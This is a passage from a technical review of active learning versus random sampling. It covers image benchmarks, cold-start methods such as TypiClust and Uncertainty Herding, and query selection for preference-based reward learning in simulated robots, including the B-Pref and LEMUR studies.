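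Active selection did better at finding names of people, places and organisations in text. In one case, a classic statistical tagger scored 73.8 when trained on randomly selected examples, 75.5 on examples it selected itself, and 75.4 on examples selected by a neural network. So examples selected by one model can help train another, at least on this task.

*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) repeated the test with newer, pretrained language models. On most data sets, transferring the selected examples from one model to another worked for some pairs of models and failed for others. It worked better with selection methods that would pick similar examples for both models.

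This matters for preference learning because developers often replace a reward model but keep the human labels. The policy is also usually a different model from the one that selected the queries, so training the policy directly on the collected pairs is the case Lowell and colleagues examined.

### Pretrained models and recent benchmarks

Pretraining makes random sampling much stronger and gives the active selection rule better predictions to work with. Emam and colleagues measured the gain for random sampling on ImageNet with a quarter of the labels. Without pretraining, an active method raised accuracy by 1.5 points over random sampling, while pretraining raised the accuracy of random sampling by more than 16 points.

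Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) examined the second effect in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*. They froze DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels, and trained a linear classifier on its output. Each round added as many labels as there were classes (100 for CIFAR-100), and they averaged results over five seeds. Every method compared except TypiClust started with the same images, chosen from the centres of clusters.

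After eight rounds on CIFAR-100, with 800 labels, random sampling reached 86.4% accuracy. BADGE reached 88.8% and margin sampling 88.3%. BALD about matched random sampling at 86.3%, while core-set selection and entropy did worse, at 84.5% and 84.0%. TypiClust, which groups the images into clusters and labels a typical image from each cluster that has no labels yet, reached 86.8% with 400 labels, more than random sampling reached with 800.

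Margin and entropy differ here only because there are 100 classes. The margin depends only on the two most likely classes, while entropy also rises when a prediction spreads a little probability over many unlikely ones. This difference does not arise in preference queries, which have only two answers.

Studies with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, have made class balance part of the standard set-up. *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) used class-balanced selection and added as many labels per round as there were classes. *Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025) started every method from the same pretrained model and compared them on five image data sets over six rounds. Random sampling averaged 62.3% accuracy after the last round, and the paper's new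 method, TFS, outperformed the existing active methods.

Other recent methods use the pretrained model's predictions as additional labels. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) combines labels for selected examples with a foundation model's predictions, and it beat a classic active learning baseline by a large margin on a noisy, unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. The advantage shrank with a weaker foundation model. Some of the gain therefore comes from the predictions rather than from better selection, and a comparison with an older active method cannot separate the two.

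Some research on language models has moved from choosing training examples to choosing labelled examples for the prompt. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes a test with 15 models in which examples similar to the question worked best for multiple-choice questions, while diverse examples worked better than similar ones for classification.

No method has won consistently in the latest benchmarks. Core-set selection did worse than random sampling in Gupte and colleagues' test and on CIFAR-10 in Emam and colleagues' test. But it was the best baseline in *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on classifying animal sounds with up to 500 labels for each of four data subsets. Averaged over the learning curve and five runs, core-set selection scored 0.460 and random sampling 0.390.

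Results also depend on which random baseline is used. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) studies three-dimensional medical scans, which are mostly background. On one data set, at the smallest label budget, plain random sampling scored 76.7 and random sampling that favoured the foreground scored 82.3. The difference was 3 to 4 points at the two larger budgets. An active method can beat plain random sampling on these scans just by selecting the foreground more often, and a much simpler rule would capture that part of the gain.

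### Where each side wins

Active selection has its best record when the model that chooses the examples is also the one being trained and already makes sensible predictions. Margin sampling is then the safest choice. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) tested several types of data and found that margin sampling was the only method significantly better than random sampling overall. It was never worse than random sampling, though other methods won on particular types of data. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) shows that a single run of margin sampling can still do worse than random sampling, even where its true average is better.

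Active selection also helps when the useful examples are rare. Random sampling then uses most of the labels on background tissue or common classes, so a rule that finds the rare examples has an easy advantage. This may also explain the better results for finding names in text, where most words are not names.

Random sampling tends to match or beat active learning when there are few labels relative to the number of features. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) tested data sets with at least 100 features, starting with at most a quarter as many labels as features. It removed noisy examples, which should favour active learning, and still found cases where margin sampling was less efficient than random sampling. A linear reward model trained on LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional representation of a text would stay within that ratio of labels to features until it had about 1,000 labels.

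Random sampling also does well when semi-supervised training or pretraining already exploits the unlabelled data, and when the labels will be used by a different model from the one that selected the examples. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) adds two more conditions, large batches and a shift between the training data and the data the model meets in use. Language-model developers usually collect preferences in large batches, from prompts that may not match what later users ask.

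Supervised benchmarks differ from preference learning mainly in label noise. Annotators usually agree on what a photograph shows, so when a classifier is unsure, more labels will normally help. Preference answers are much noisier, and margin sampling would use many labels on pairs that are truly tied. BALD is designed to avoid such pairs, but in these benchmarks it did worse than random sampling on tabular data and only matched it on pretrained image features.

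## Experiments with very few labels: the cold-start problem

In the supervised benchmarks, every method usually started with labels for some randomly chosen examples. When the whole labeling budget is small, most active methods only match random sampling and some do considerably worse, as in Mittal and colleagues' small-budget runs. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

### Why uncertainty sampling fails early

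A model trained on very few labels can misjudge its own uncertainty. Suppose a reward model for chatbot answers has seen 20 comparisons, and the longer answer won 17 of them. The model may learn little more than to prefer longer answers. Its predictions would then be confident whenever the lengths differ and close to 50% only when they match, so uncertainty sampling would select pairs of equal length for labeling. A pair in which a short, correct answer beats a long, wrong one would expose the mistake, but uncertainty sampling would rank such pairs last. Random sampling would include some of them by chance. An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, and models trained on the same 20 labels may all learn the same preference for length.

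More accurate uncertainty estimates would not solve the problem, according to an experiment in *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022). They trained a network on all the labels in CIFAR-10 and used its margins, which are far more reliable, to choose examples for a second network. The second network started with 10 labels and received 10 more per round. Averaged over 100 networks, choosing the examples with the smallest margins led to poor accuracy, lower than even the ordinary uncertainty methods achieved. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary methods did better because their estimates were so noisy that they chose almost at random. The reliable margins probably did badly because an image that is hard for even a fully trained network to classify is atypical, so its label gives little information about ordinary images. With many labels, the same margins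 worked well.

Redundant batches, such as those Melo and colleagues found with BALD, add to the problem. If the labeling budget covers only a few batches, a single redundant batch wastes a large part of it.

### Typical examples first

Hacohen and colleagues argue that low and high budgets need opposite strategies, and they support this with a simple model. The data fall into an easy region and a hard one, and a separate learner handles each. In their example, the easy region holds 80% of the data and the overall error is

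E = 0.8·exp(−m₁) + 0.2·exp(−0.1·m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions. At the start, a label in the easy region lowers the error 40 times as fast as one in the hard region (0.8 against 0.2 × 0.1). That advantage shrinks quickly as easy labels accumulate. Random sampling splits the labels 80:20, and with that split the two regions become equally worthwhile at a total of about 4.7 labels. Below that number it pays to shift labels towards the easy region, and above it towards the hard one. The figure of 4.7 has no meaning for real data, since the scale of the formula is arbitrary.

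They prove that the best strategy moves from easy to hard in this way for a broad class of error curves, including well-behaved ones that fall at least exponentially fast. The easy region has to be large enough, and in the example the advice reverses if that region holds less than about 9% of the data. The theorem also assumes that the error eventually reaches zero, so it does not strictly apply to reward models trained on noisy answers.

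Their selection method, TypiClust, looks for typical examples and ignores the classifier's predictions. It first trains a network on the unlabelled images with self-supervision, to get a representation in which similar images lie close together. It then divides the images into as many clusters as there will be labels at the end of the round, which guarantees enough clusters without any labels. From the largest of these, it picks the image with the highest typicality:

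typicality(x) = 1 / (average distance from x to its 20 nearest neighbours)

Since none of this requires a label, TypiClust can choose the first batch as well as the later ones.

Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and subsets of ImageNet with 50, 100 and 200 classes, mostly adding one to ten labels per class in each round. The seven other active methods, which included margin sampling, BALD, BADGE and core-set selection, matched random sampling or did worse. TypiClust beat random sampling by a large margin, whether the classifier trained from scratch, used the self-supervised representation, or also learned from unlabelled images. In semi-supervised training on CIFAR-10 with 10 labels, TypiClust's choices led to 93.2% accuracy, which the researchers report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

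Class coverage explains part of that gap. Ten images drawn at random from ten equally common classes cover only 6.5 of the classes on average, and the classifier gets no labels for the rest. TypiClust's selections were closer to the true class proportions. TypiClust also beat a random baseline with equal numbers from every class, so typicality seems to contribute too. In ablations on CIFAR-10, replacing the typical image in each cluster with a random or atypical one lowered accuracy. Picking typical images without clustering also lowered it, because many of them look alike.

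The evidence for choosing the first batch actively is less consistent. TypiClust beat the other methods even when it started from the same random batch, and it did better still when it chose its own first batch. But *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 comparison on four data sets in which random first batches did as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods.

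### Covering the pool

Another way to choose representative examples is to place the labels so that as much of the pool as possible lies close to one. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, start from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest labelled image. For any radius δ, they prove that

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

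Coverage is the share of images within a distance δ of a labelled one. Purity is the share of images whose neighbours within δ all belong to the same class. Increasing δ raises coverage and lowers purity.

In these terms, core-set selection requires full coverage and minimizes the radius. With few labels the radius has to be very large, so purity falls sharply and the bound becomes useless. The most distant points also determine which points are selected. In an illustration with five labels for 600 points, core-set selection picked only outliers.

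Yehuda and colleagues' method, ProbCover, fixes the radius and maximises coverage. It repeatedly picks the image with the most uncovered neighbours and marks those neighbours as covered. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Estimating purity would need labels, so the method uses clusters in place of classes and takes the largest radius at which at least 95% of the neighbourhoods are pure. Yehuda and colleagues report that ProbCover significantly outperformed other active methods on several image data sets when the budget was close to the number of classes.

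ProbCover's weak point is its radius δ, because it treats two images 0.99δ apart as equivalent and two images 1.01δ apart as unrelated. In *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024) found that ProbCover's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on δ and that the 95% rule often failed to find a good value. Tuning δ on held-out labels would use up much of a small label budget. Their alternative, MaxHerding, uses a similarity measure that decreases smoothly with distance, and maximises the average similarity between each image and its closest labelled image. Its accuracy barely changed when they varied how quickly similarity decreased.

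These bounds assume that every example has one correct label. If labellers agree on only 70% of comparisons, the label of the closest labelled pair will often be wrong for a new pair, even when the two pairs are practically identical. Coverage-based selection would still spread the queries over the pool, but a reward model would need several labels in each neighbourhood to average out the noise.

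### One method for all budgets

A developer rarely knows in advance whether a labeling budget counts as low or high. In *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), Hacohen and Weinshall tried to detect this automatically by comparing typical and atypical selections with random ones before choosing a strategy. In *Uncertainty Herding* (2024), Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland could not replicate those results and got very inconsistent estimates of whether the budget was low or high. They instead built a method that shifts gradually from a low-budget to a high-budget strategy.

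Uncertainty Herding keeps MaxHerding's measure of coverage but weights each image by how uncertain the classifier is about it. For a set S of labelled images and a pool of N, the score is

score(S) = (1/N) · Σ U(x) · [highest similarity between x and any image in S]

where the sum runs over the pool and U(x) is the uncertainty about image x. The method adds whichever image raises the score most, then repeats.

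Two settings move the method from coverage towards uncertainty sampling. The first is a temperature, which softens the classifier's predictions. After each round, the program trains a classifier on part of the labelled data and chooses the temperature that makes its confidence match its accuracy on the rest. A classifier trained on few labels is usually inaccurate and overconfident, so the chosen temperature is high. This flattens the predictions and makes U almost the same for every image, so the score in effect measures only coverage.

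The second setting is the radius, which the program sets to the smallest distance between any two labelled images. It shrinks as labels accumulate. Suppose 50 near-identical images each have an uncertainty of 0.3 and one outlier has 0.9. With a wide radius, labelling one of the 50 covers them all and adds 15 to the sum, while labelling the outlier adds only 0.9. With a tiny radius, each image covers only itself, so the outlier adds 0.9, a typical image adds 0.3, and the method becomes uncertainty sampling.

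Bae and colleagues compared ten active methods with random sampling on five image data sets. They trained the CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch and the ImageNet classifier on fixed pretrained features. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from random sampling, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, low budget | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, high | ImageNet, low | ImageNet, high |
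| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin sampling | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| BADGE | −0.5 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Core-set selection | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −6.6 | −12 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

Uncertainty Herding was the only one of the ten methods to beat random sampling at every budget on every data set. Its lead over the best uncertainty-based methods was large at low budgets and about a point or less at high ones. Its temperature and radius both matter. When they were fixed, the method did slightly worse than MaxHerding at low and middle budgets and worse than margin sampling at high ones.

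Bae and colleagues set the boundaries between low, middle and high budgets by hand, and they describe each regime by the type of method that wins in it. The reversal between margin sampling and TypiClust may therefore look neater in the table than it would with boundaries fixed in advance. The choice of boundaries doesn't affect the comparison between Uncertainty Herding and random sampling. Core-set selection's results are harder to explain, since Yehuda and colleagues' analysis supports using it at high budgets, but it lost badly there too.

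Margin sampling beat random sampling on ImageNet even at the low budget, probably because of the pretrained features.

### The first preference queries

Preference-learning systems usually begin with random queries. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) starts with a full batch of them, but it describes the first queries as more informative than later ones and therefore suggests starting with small batches and increasing their size. With a fixed batch of ten, the program learns nothing until it has ten answers, whereas batches of one, two, three and four would let it refit three times before the tenth answer. A later paper on the same approach, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), repeats the suggestion. Both papers leave testing it to future work.

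The first queries are the most valuable in these methods, despite the cold-start problem, probably because the methods compute a posterior over reward functions by sampling. Their uncertainty can therefore be meaningful before the first answer arrives. The delivery robot's binary search is the extreme case, since its first question, about 500 metres, is already the best one. Cold start is mainly a problem for neural reward models, which have no such posterior.

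Pretrained features are one remedy for the cold-start problem. Zhao and Jun use them in a test with a frozen language model, although their first algorithm still needs a warm-up batch.

Another approach is to generate provisional labels. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which items vary most, to guess which item in a pair people would prefer. A model trained on these guesses chooses queries for a simulated noisy respondent. The paper reports consistently higher accuracy than standard active learning strategies when labels are scarce.

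That result supports the warm-up more than the selection rule. Measuring the effect of selection alone requires a comparison with random queries that start from the same provisional labels. The approach also depends on the main direction of variation matching what people care about. That is plausible for economic indicators that rise and fall together, but for chatbot answers the main direction could be length or topic. The analysis doesn't show which end of a direction people prefer, so that has to come from outside knowledge or a few real answers.

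Language-model developers often have information about preferences before they collect any new labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from an uncertainty-based method. It first trained every policy on the preferred answers in an existing data set, which resembles starting from other users' preferences and leaves less to learn from the first queries. The study did not test coverage-based selection or a schedule like Uncertainty Herding's, although two of its authors helped develop MaxHerding.

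Applying typicality to preferences, unlike images, also requires choosing two answers to compare. TypiClust could find a typical prompt, but it would not choose the answers, and the answers to a typical prompt can still be tied.

### Where the curves cross

A method that loses to random sampling at 100 labels may have a cold-start problem, or it may never work. To tell which, experimenters need to compare it with random sampling at many label budgets. In a cold-start failure, the method starts out no better than random sampling and overtakes it as labels accumulate, as margin sampling does on CIFAR-10. In the same experiments, core-set selection does worse than random sampling at every budget tested.

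Below the budget at which the curves cross, random sampling or a coverage-based method is the better choice, but no general rule predicts where that budget lies. Hacohen and colleagues warn that in complex problems the low-budget regime may include many labels, and their usual measure, labels per class, doesn't apply to preferences.

Averaging over the whole learning curve, as Lu and colleagues did, can hide the point where two methods cross. A method that is 2 points behind random sampling for the first half of the curve and 2 points ahead for the second half gets the same average score as random sampling. If both methods have nearly used up the pool, a shrinking lead does not show that selection has stopped working. Early results depend heavily on which few examples come first, so experiments should start both methods from the same first batches and repeat the comparison over many seeds.

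A more direct test is to repeat the experiment with a larger random first batch. If a method does worse than random sampling when it starts from 50 random labels but better when it starts from 500, its early failure was a cold start. Those 500 labels still count towards the method's total. Suppose random sampling needs 1,500 labels to reach some accuracy, and the active method needs 500 random labels plus 600 chosen ones. The active method saves 40% of the labels needed after the first batch, but only 27% of the total.

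## Simulated robots and simulated teachers

Researchers who train simulated robots on preferences usually test their methods with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries using a reward function they wrote in advance. The learning system receives only the answers. Since the researchers know the true reward, they can measure how much of it the system has learned. They can also repeat each run with many random seeds, because no person has to answer the queries.

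Active selection does best in these tests when the reward depends on only a few unknown numbers. With neural-network reward models, the results are less consistent, and random sampling does better on some tasks.

### A belief over a few weights

In the simplest studies, the reward of a trajectory (one complete stretch of the robot's behaviour) is a weighted sum of d features:

R = w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + … + w_d·φ_d

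A driving simulator might have four features, which measure the car's speed, its heading, its distance from another car and how well it keeps to its lane. The program can compute the features itself, so learning the reward means finding four weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory has the higher reward, so researchers limit the length of the weight vector.

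At first, the program treats all weight vectors as equally plausible. Suppose it then shows the person two trajectories, A and B, where A is one unit faster but keeps half a unit less distance from the other car. If the person prefers A and never makes mistakes, the weight on speed must be more than half the weight on distance, so the program can discard all other weight vectors. Each query defines a plane through the origin of the space of weights, and the answer shows which side the true weight vector is on. Queries with other trade-offs define planes at other angles, and the plausible region shrinks to a narrow cone around the direction of the true weight vector.

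Under the Bradley–Terry model, no answer rules out a weight vector completely. The program multiplies the plausibility of each vector by the probability of the observed answer under that vector, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the program represents it with a sample of a hundred or a thousand weight vectors.

### Volume removal

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal for this setting in 2017. The rule picks the query whose answer should remove the most plausibility before rescaling. If p̄ is the average probability, over the sampled weight vectors, that the person prefers A, the expected volume removed is

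p̄·(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)·p̄ = 2·p̄·(1 − p̄)

This is largest, at 0.5, when p̄ = 0.5, so volume removal ranks pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling does and gives pure toss-ups the top score.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that showing the same trajectory twice is always an optimal query under this rule. If four weight vectors are equally plausible before such a query and the person answers "A", they are still equally plausible afterward.

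| | Same trajectory twice | Two different trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability each vector gives to "A" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Plausibility before rescaling | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.225, 0.225, 0.025, 0.025 |
| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plausibility after rescaling | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 |

Both queries remove half the volume. When the trajectories are identical, every weight vector's probability shrinks by the same proportion, so rescaling restores the original belief and the program learns nothing.

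Near-identical trajectories are almost as bad. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that wants to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second all equally plausible. Volume removal would have it ask a person to compare 4.9 with 5.1. That comparison divides the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search procedure, which rarely finds the best query under the rule and settles for a locally good one that happens to be informative. The proof also depends on the formula for the probability of each answer. To speed up its sampling, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* replaced the Bradley–Terry probability with the smaller of 1 and exp(w·ψ). Here ψ is the difference between the two trajectories' features,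 with its sign reversed if the person prefers B. For identical trajectories, this approximation gives both answers a probability of 1, so the expected volume removed would be zero under a selection rule built on it.

### Information gain and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, which is 0 bits for the repeated trajectory in the example above and 0.53 bits for the two different ones. Information gain subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions, which they interpret as the person's own uncertainty about the answer. Subtracting it favours queries that the program cannot predict but the person can answer easily. Information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal.

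Choosing the most informative query each time is a greedy strategy because it ignores later queries. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if this strategy can ask ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best sequence, it collects at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information that sequence would. Guaranteeing 95% of the information therefore takes about three times as many queries. The proof assumes a finite set of candidates and exact computation. It compares the strategy with the best sequence, so it does not imply that the strategy needs fewer labels than random sampling.

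Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The researchers assign each query a penalty that reflects, for example, the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when no remaining query is expected to provide more information than its penalty. Volume removal can't provide such a rule because a query whose answer is a pure toss-up always gets the maximum score, however much the program has already learned. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty using 100 simulated people and tested the rule on 100 others. In every system they tried, the program stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalties was highest.

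### Learning curves with three to six features

*Asking Easy Questions* tested the two selection rules on an abstract linear system, a simulated car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, and Fetch, a mobile robot whose arm reaches for a goal among obstacles. The last three each had four features. The program chose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs of trajectories, and the teachers were 100 simulated people with random weights.

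The measure was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and each sampled one, averaged over the samples. Alignment is 1 when the directions match, and an angle of 26 degrees gives 0.9. Information gain reached high alignment with fewer queries than volume removal in all four systems, whether or not the simulated people could answer "about equal".

Random queries are only a small part of that study. Bıyık and colleagues counted how often the simulated people chose the trajectory with the lower reward. Information gain led to slightly fewer such mistakes than random queries and significantly fewer than volume removal, and the reduction was largest in the early queries. Random pairs are often easy to answer because their trajectories differ a lot, but many of them give the program little new information.

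*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* compares the learning curves of volume removal and random sampling on an abstract system and on five simulated tasks with three to six features. On the abstract system, where the teacher's answers were noisy, choosing one query at a time worked best on average over ten runs, followed by choosing batches of ten and then random sampling. On the five tasks, the batch methods clearly beat random sampling. The researchers attribute this to redundancy among the random queries. One-at-a-time selection did poorly on two of the five tasks, a lunar lander and the tossing robot.

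The study does not convert these curves into label savings. In a trial with people, 70 answers per person were enough to teach sensible driving and 100 were enough to teach reasonable tossing.

Two details make the five tasks favourable to active selection. Their simulated teacher never made a mistake, and theory predicts the largest savings when answers are perfect. The true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the program used. Alignment can also exaggerate the practical benefit, because a robot may choose the same trajectory with an alignment of 0.9 as with 0.99.

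### The time it takes to choose

One-at-a-time selection must draw a new sample of weight vectors and search for the best pair before each query. Choosing ten queries together spreads this work over ten answers, but the program then updates its distribution over the weights less often.

The batch methods begin with the 200 highest-scoring pairs out of 500,000. Greedy selection takes the top ten. Medoid selection groups the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. A variant, boundary medoids, first discards every pair not on the outer edge of the cloud of feature differences. Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and drops the one with the lower score, until ten remain.

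On the abstract system, greedy selection performed worst of these methods and successive elimination best, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Greedy batches contain many similar queries. They may also suffer from volume removal's central flaw, which is that pairs of trajectories with nearly equal features score highly under any belief. These pairs lie close together, so spreading out the batch, especially towards the edge, moves it away from them. Part of the gain from diversity could therefore come from avoiding near-identical trajectories.

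The table gives the average computation time per query, in seconds.

| Task | Features | One at a time | Successive elimination, batches of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 4 | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing | 4 | 149.3 | 3.9 |

The comparison somewhat favours the batch methods because they chose from pairs sampled in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space of trajectories. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that one-at-a-time selection would still be slow with a fixed set of pairs, because it has to resample the weights before each query.

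These times matter when a person is waiting. Suppose a person takes 5 seconds per answer on the driving task, and an active method needs 50 answers where random sampling needs 100. The active method would save about 4 minutes of answering, but one-at-a-time selection would add 66 minutes of computing and batch selection about 5. Even the batch method would take slightly longer overall than random sampling. Faster or parallel hardware would reduce the waiting. The calculation also changes if each answer takes a minute, or if many people answer the same batch.

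The 2018 study attributes the poor results of one-at-a-time selection on the lunar lander and tossing tasks to the search, which can get stuck at a poor query. A year later, Bıyık and colleagues argued that volume removal is usable only because the search gets stuck. Both explanations can be true, since a locally optimal query may be more or less informative than a random one. When Bıyık and colleagues reran most of their comparisons with a continuous search instead of a fixed set of pairs, information gain still performed better.

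### Disagreement among neural networks

A short list of features rarely captures what people want from video games or robots with complicated bodies. A neural network can learn the reward from raw observations instead, but it needs far more labels. Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels for most simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for Atari games. Their system selected queries based on the disagreement among three networks.

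To measure the effect of that selection rule, they ran the same system with random queries on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. A simulated teacher labeled each pair by preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Each curve averaged five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games.

In discussing their results, Christiano and colleagues do not name the tasks on which disagreement selection reduced performance or give an average gain over random sampling. Small differences would be hard to interpret because they found that training on a learned reward tends to be less stable than training on the true one, and three runs per game are too few to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

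They also tested a version with a single reward model. Disagreement can't be measured with one network, so this version also had to use random queries. Comparing it with the full system would mix two effects, because the ensemble both averages the rewards used to train the policy and scores the candidate queries. Only the version with random queries and all three networks isolates the effect of the selection rule.

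Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to select queries by the expected value of the information each would provide, but left this to later work. Their discussion of the other changes focuses on larger effects. For instance, collecting all the labels at the start of training led to poor policies, because the robot's behaviour changed and the reward model had never seen the new behaviour.

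### B-Pref: six teachers and six ways to choose

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers that make particular kinds of mistakes. They argued that perfect answers are unrealistic and that testing every new algorithm with people would be too slow. The benchmark includes two walking tasks, one with a two-legged robot (Walker) and one with a four-legged robot (Quadruped), and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target.

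Each teacher sees two clips, each 50 time steps long for the walking robots or 25 for the arm, and compares them using the true reward. Each imperfect teacher differs from the perfect one in one respect.

| Teacher | How it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
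| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips earn very little reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the clips' rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, by a factor of 0.9 per step |

The myopic teacher judges a clip mostly by its ending. The last seven of the clip's 50 steps carry just over half the total weight, and the first step has about 0.6% of the weight of the last.

Reward scales differ across tasks, so Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for skipping and ties according to the robot's progress. Both equal 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of one clip. As the robot improves, the teacher needs a larger difference in reward to prefer one clip. They kept β = 1 for the stochastic teacher on every task, even though its reliability also depends on the reward scale.

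Lee and colleagues score an algorithm by dividing its true reward by that of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from preferences worked as well as learning from the true reward. For the arm, they use the success rate. They report the interquartile mean of ten runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarters.

Their first experiment compared two complete algorithms. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, while PEBBLE reuses old experience and recomputes its rewards whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both algorithms did well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, answers from the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle's. Both algorithms used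 disagreement selection, so this experiment gives no evidence about selection.

The second experiment compared six ways of choosing queries, using PEBBLE on the four-legged robot, with total budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels. Every method picked its queries from random pairs of stored clips, in sessions of 100 or 200 queries. Three methods used random sampling, ensemble disagreement and the entropy of a single reward model's prediction. A coverage method, much like core-set selection, chose pairs that were far apart in their recorded states. Two hybrids shortlisted pairs, one by disagreement and the other by entropy, then applied coverage to the shortlist.

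Disagreement and entropy produced the best walkers. Coverage did not improve on random sampling and took longer to compute, which matches core-set selection's poor record on images. The hybrids did worse than disagreement or entropy alone, so near-duplicate queries were probably not a serious problem in this task, even though each session included 100 or 200 queries and the reward model could learn from them only afterwards.

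Lee and colleagues used the equal teacher to check whether entropy selection wastes labels on ties. Both uncertainty methods received more "equal" answers than the other methods, yet they trained better policies. Their explanation is that uncertain queries give the reward model a lot of information. The type of answer probably helped too, because an "equal" answer from this teacher reliably indicates that two clips earn similar rewards, and the reward model learns from it directly. A teacher forced to choose one clip by coin toss would give much less information about the same pair.

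The same study tested how to spread the labels over training. Earlier work on robots with a few features had suggested starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Lee and colleagues tried a schedule of this kind, and one that starts large and shrinks, using PEBBLE and the oracle teacher. On most tasks, neither was much better than asking the same number of queries in every session.

The positive result for active selection in B-Pref therefore comes from one algorithm on one of the benchmark's four tasks. Ten runs make it more reliable than Christiano and colleagues' results for individual games, but the study did not test the selection methods on the other walking robot or the arm. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of design choices vary with the task.

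### How much behaviour each query shows

A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains robots for several teachers with conflicting preferences, such as one who wants a simulated cheetah to run fast and another who wants it to save energy. The system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers, then trains a set of policies that balance the teachers' preferences in different ways. By default, it chooses queries at random.

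Adikari and colleagues tested entropy selection on the cheetah with two scripted teachers and five seeds. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and queried the teacher on the most uncertain ones. With both teachers, the resulting policies consistently outperformed those trained on random queries, but only by a small margin. They kept random sampling as their default because it achieves most of the performance without the extra computing.

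Adikari and colleagues also varied the length of the clips, with 300 queries per teacher. Clips of 1 or 35 steps led to faster learning at first, but progress stalled after about 200,000 training steps. Learning with 50-step clips was slower at first, but it overtook learning with the shorter clips and kept improving. They concluded that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which clips the program selects.

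That conclusion depends on how they measure the effort a query takes. Their experiment fixed the number of queries, and a scripted teacher judges 50 steps as easily as one. Christiano and colleagues measured the trade-off with people, who took a while to understand very short clips. For longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so part of their benefit requires additional human time.

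The comparison also varies clip length fiftyfold but tests only one selection rule. A better rule might have closed some of the gap, and Adikari and colleagues did not test information gain or ensemble disagreement. Their candidate clips came from behaviour the robot recorded while exploring before training began. If later policies behave very differently, even the most informative of these clips may reveal little about them.

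### Where simulated teachers differ from people

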